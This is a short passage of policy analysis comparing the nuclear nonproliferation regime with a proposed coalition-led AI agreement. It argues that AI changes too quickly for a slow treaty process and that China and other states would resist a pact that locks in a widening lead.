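The nuclear powers also had more than sixteen years to work out their rules, from Eisenhower's speech to the NPT's entry into force. During that time, reactors changed slowly and nuclear bombs remained the same basic kind of weapon. An AI agreement that took as long would regulate systems that did not exist when work on it began.

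The greatest difference is that a coalition would want its lead to grow. Non-nuclear states that joined the NPT accepted an inequality they already understood, and many of them had a powerful ally to protect them. The treaty did not require the Soviet Union to accept American superiority, and the two superpowers could still destroy each other after signing it. An entente would ask China to stop competing just as the gap was widening, and ask other states to rely on a coalition that might soon need them far less.
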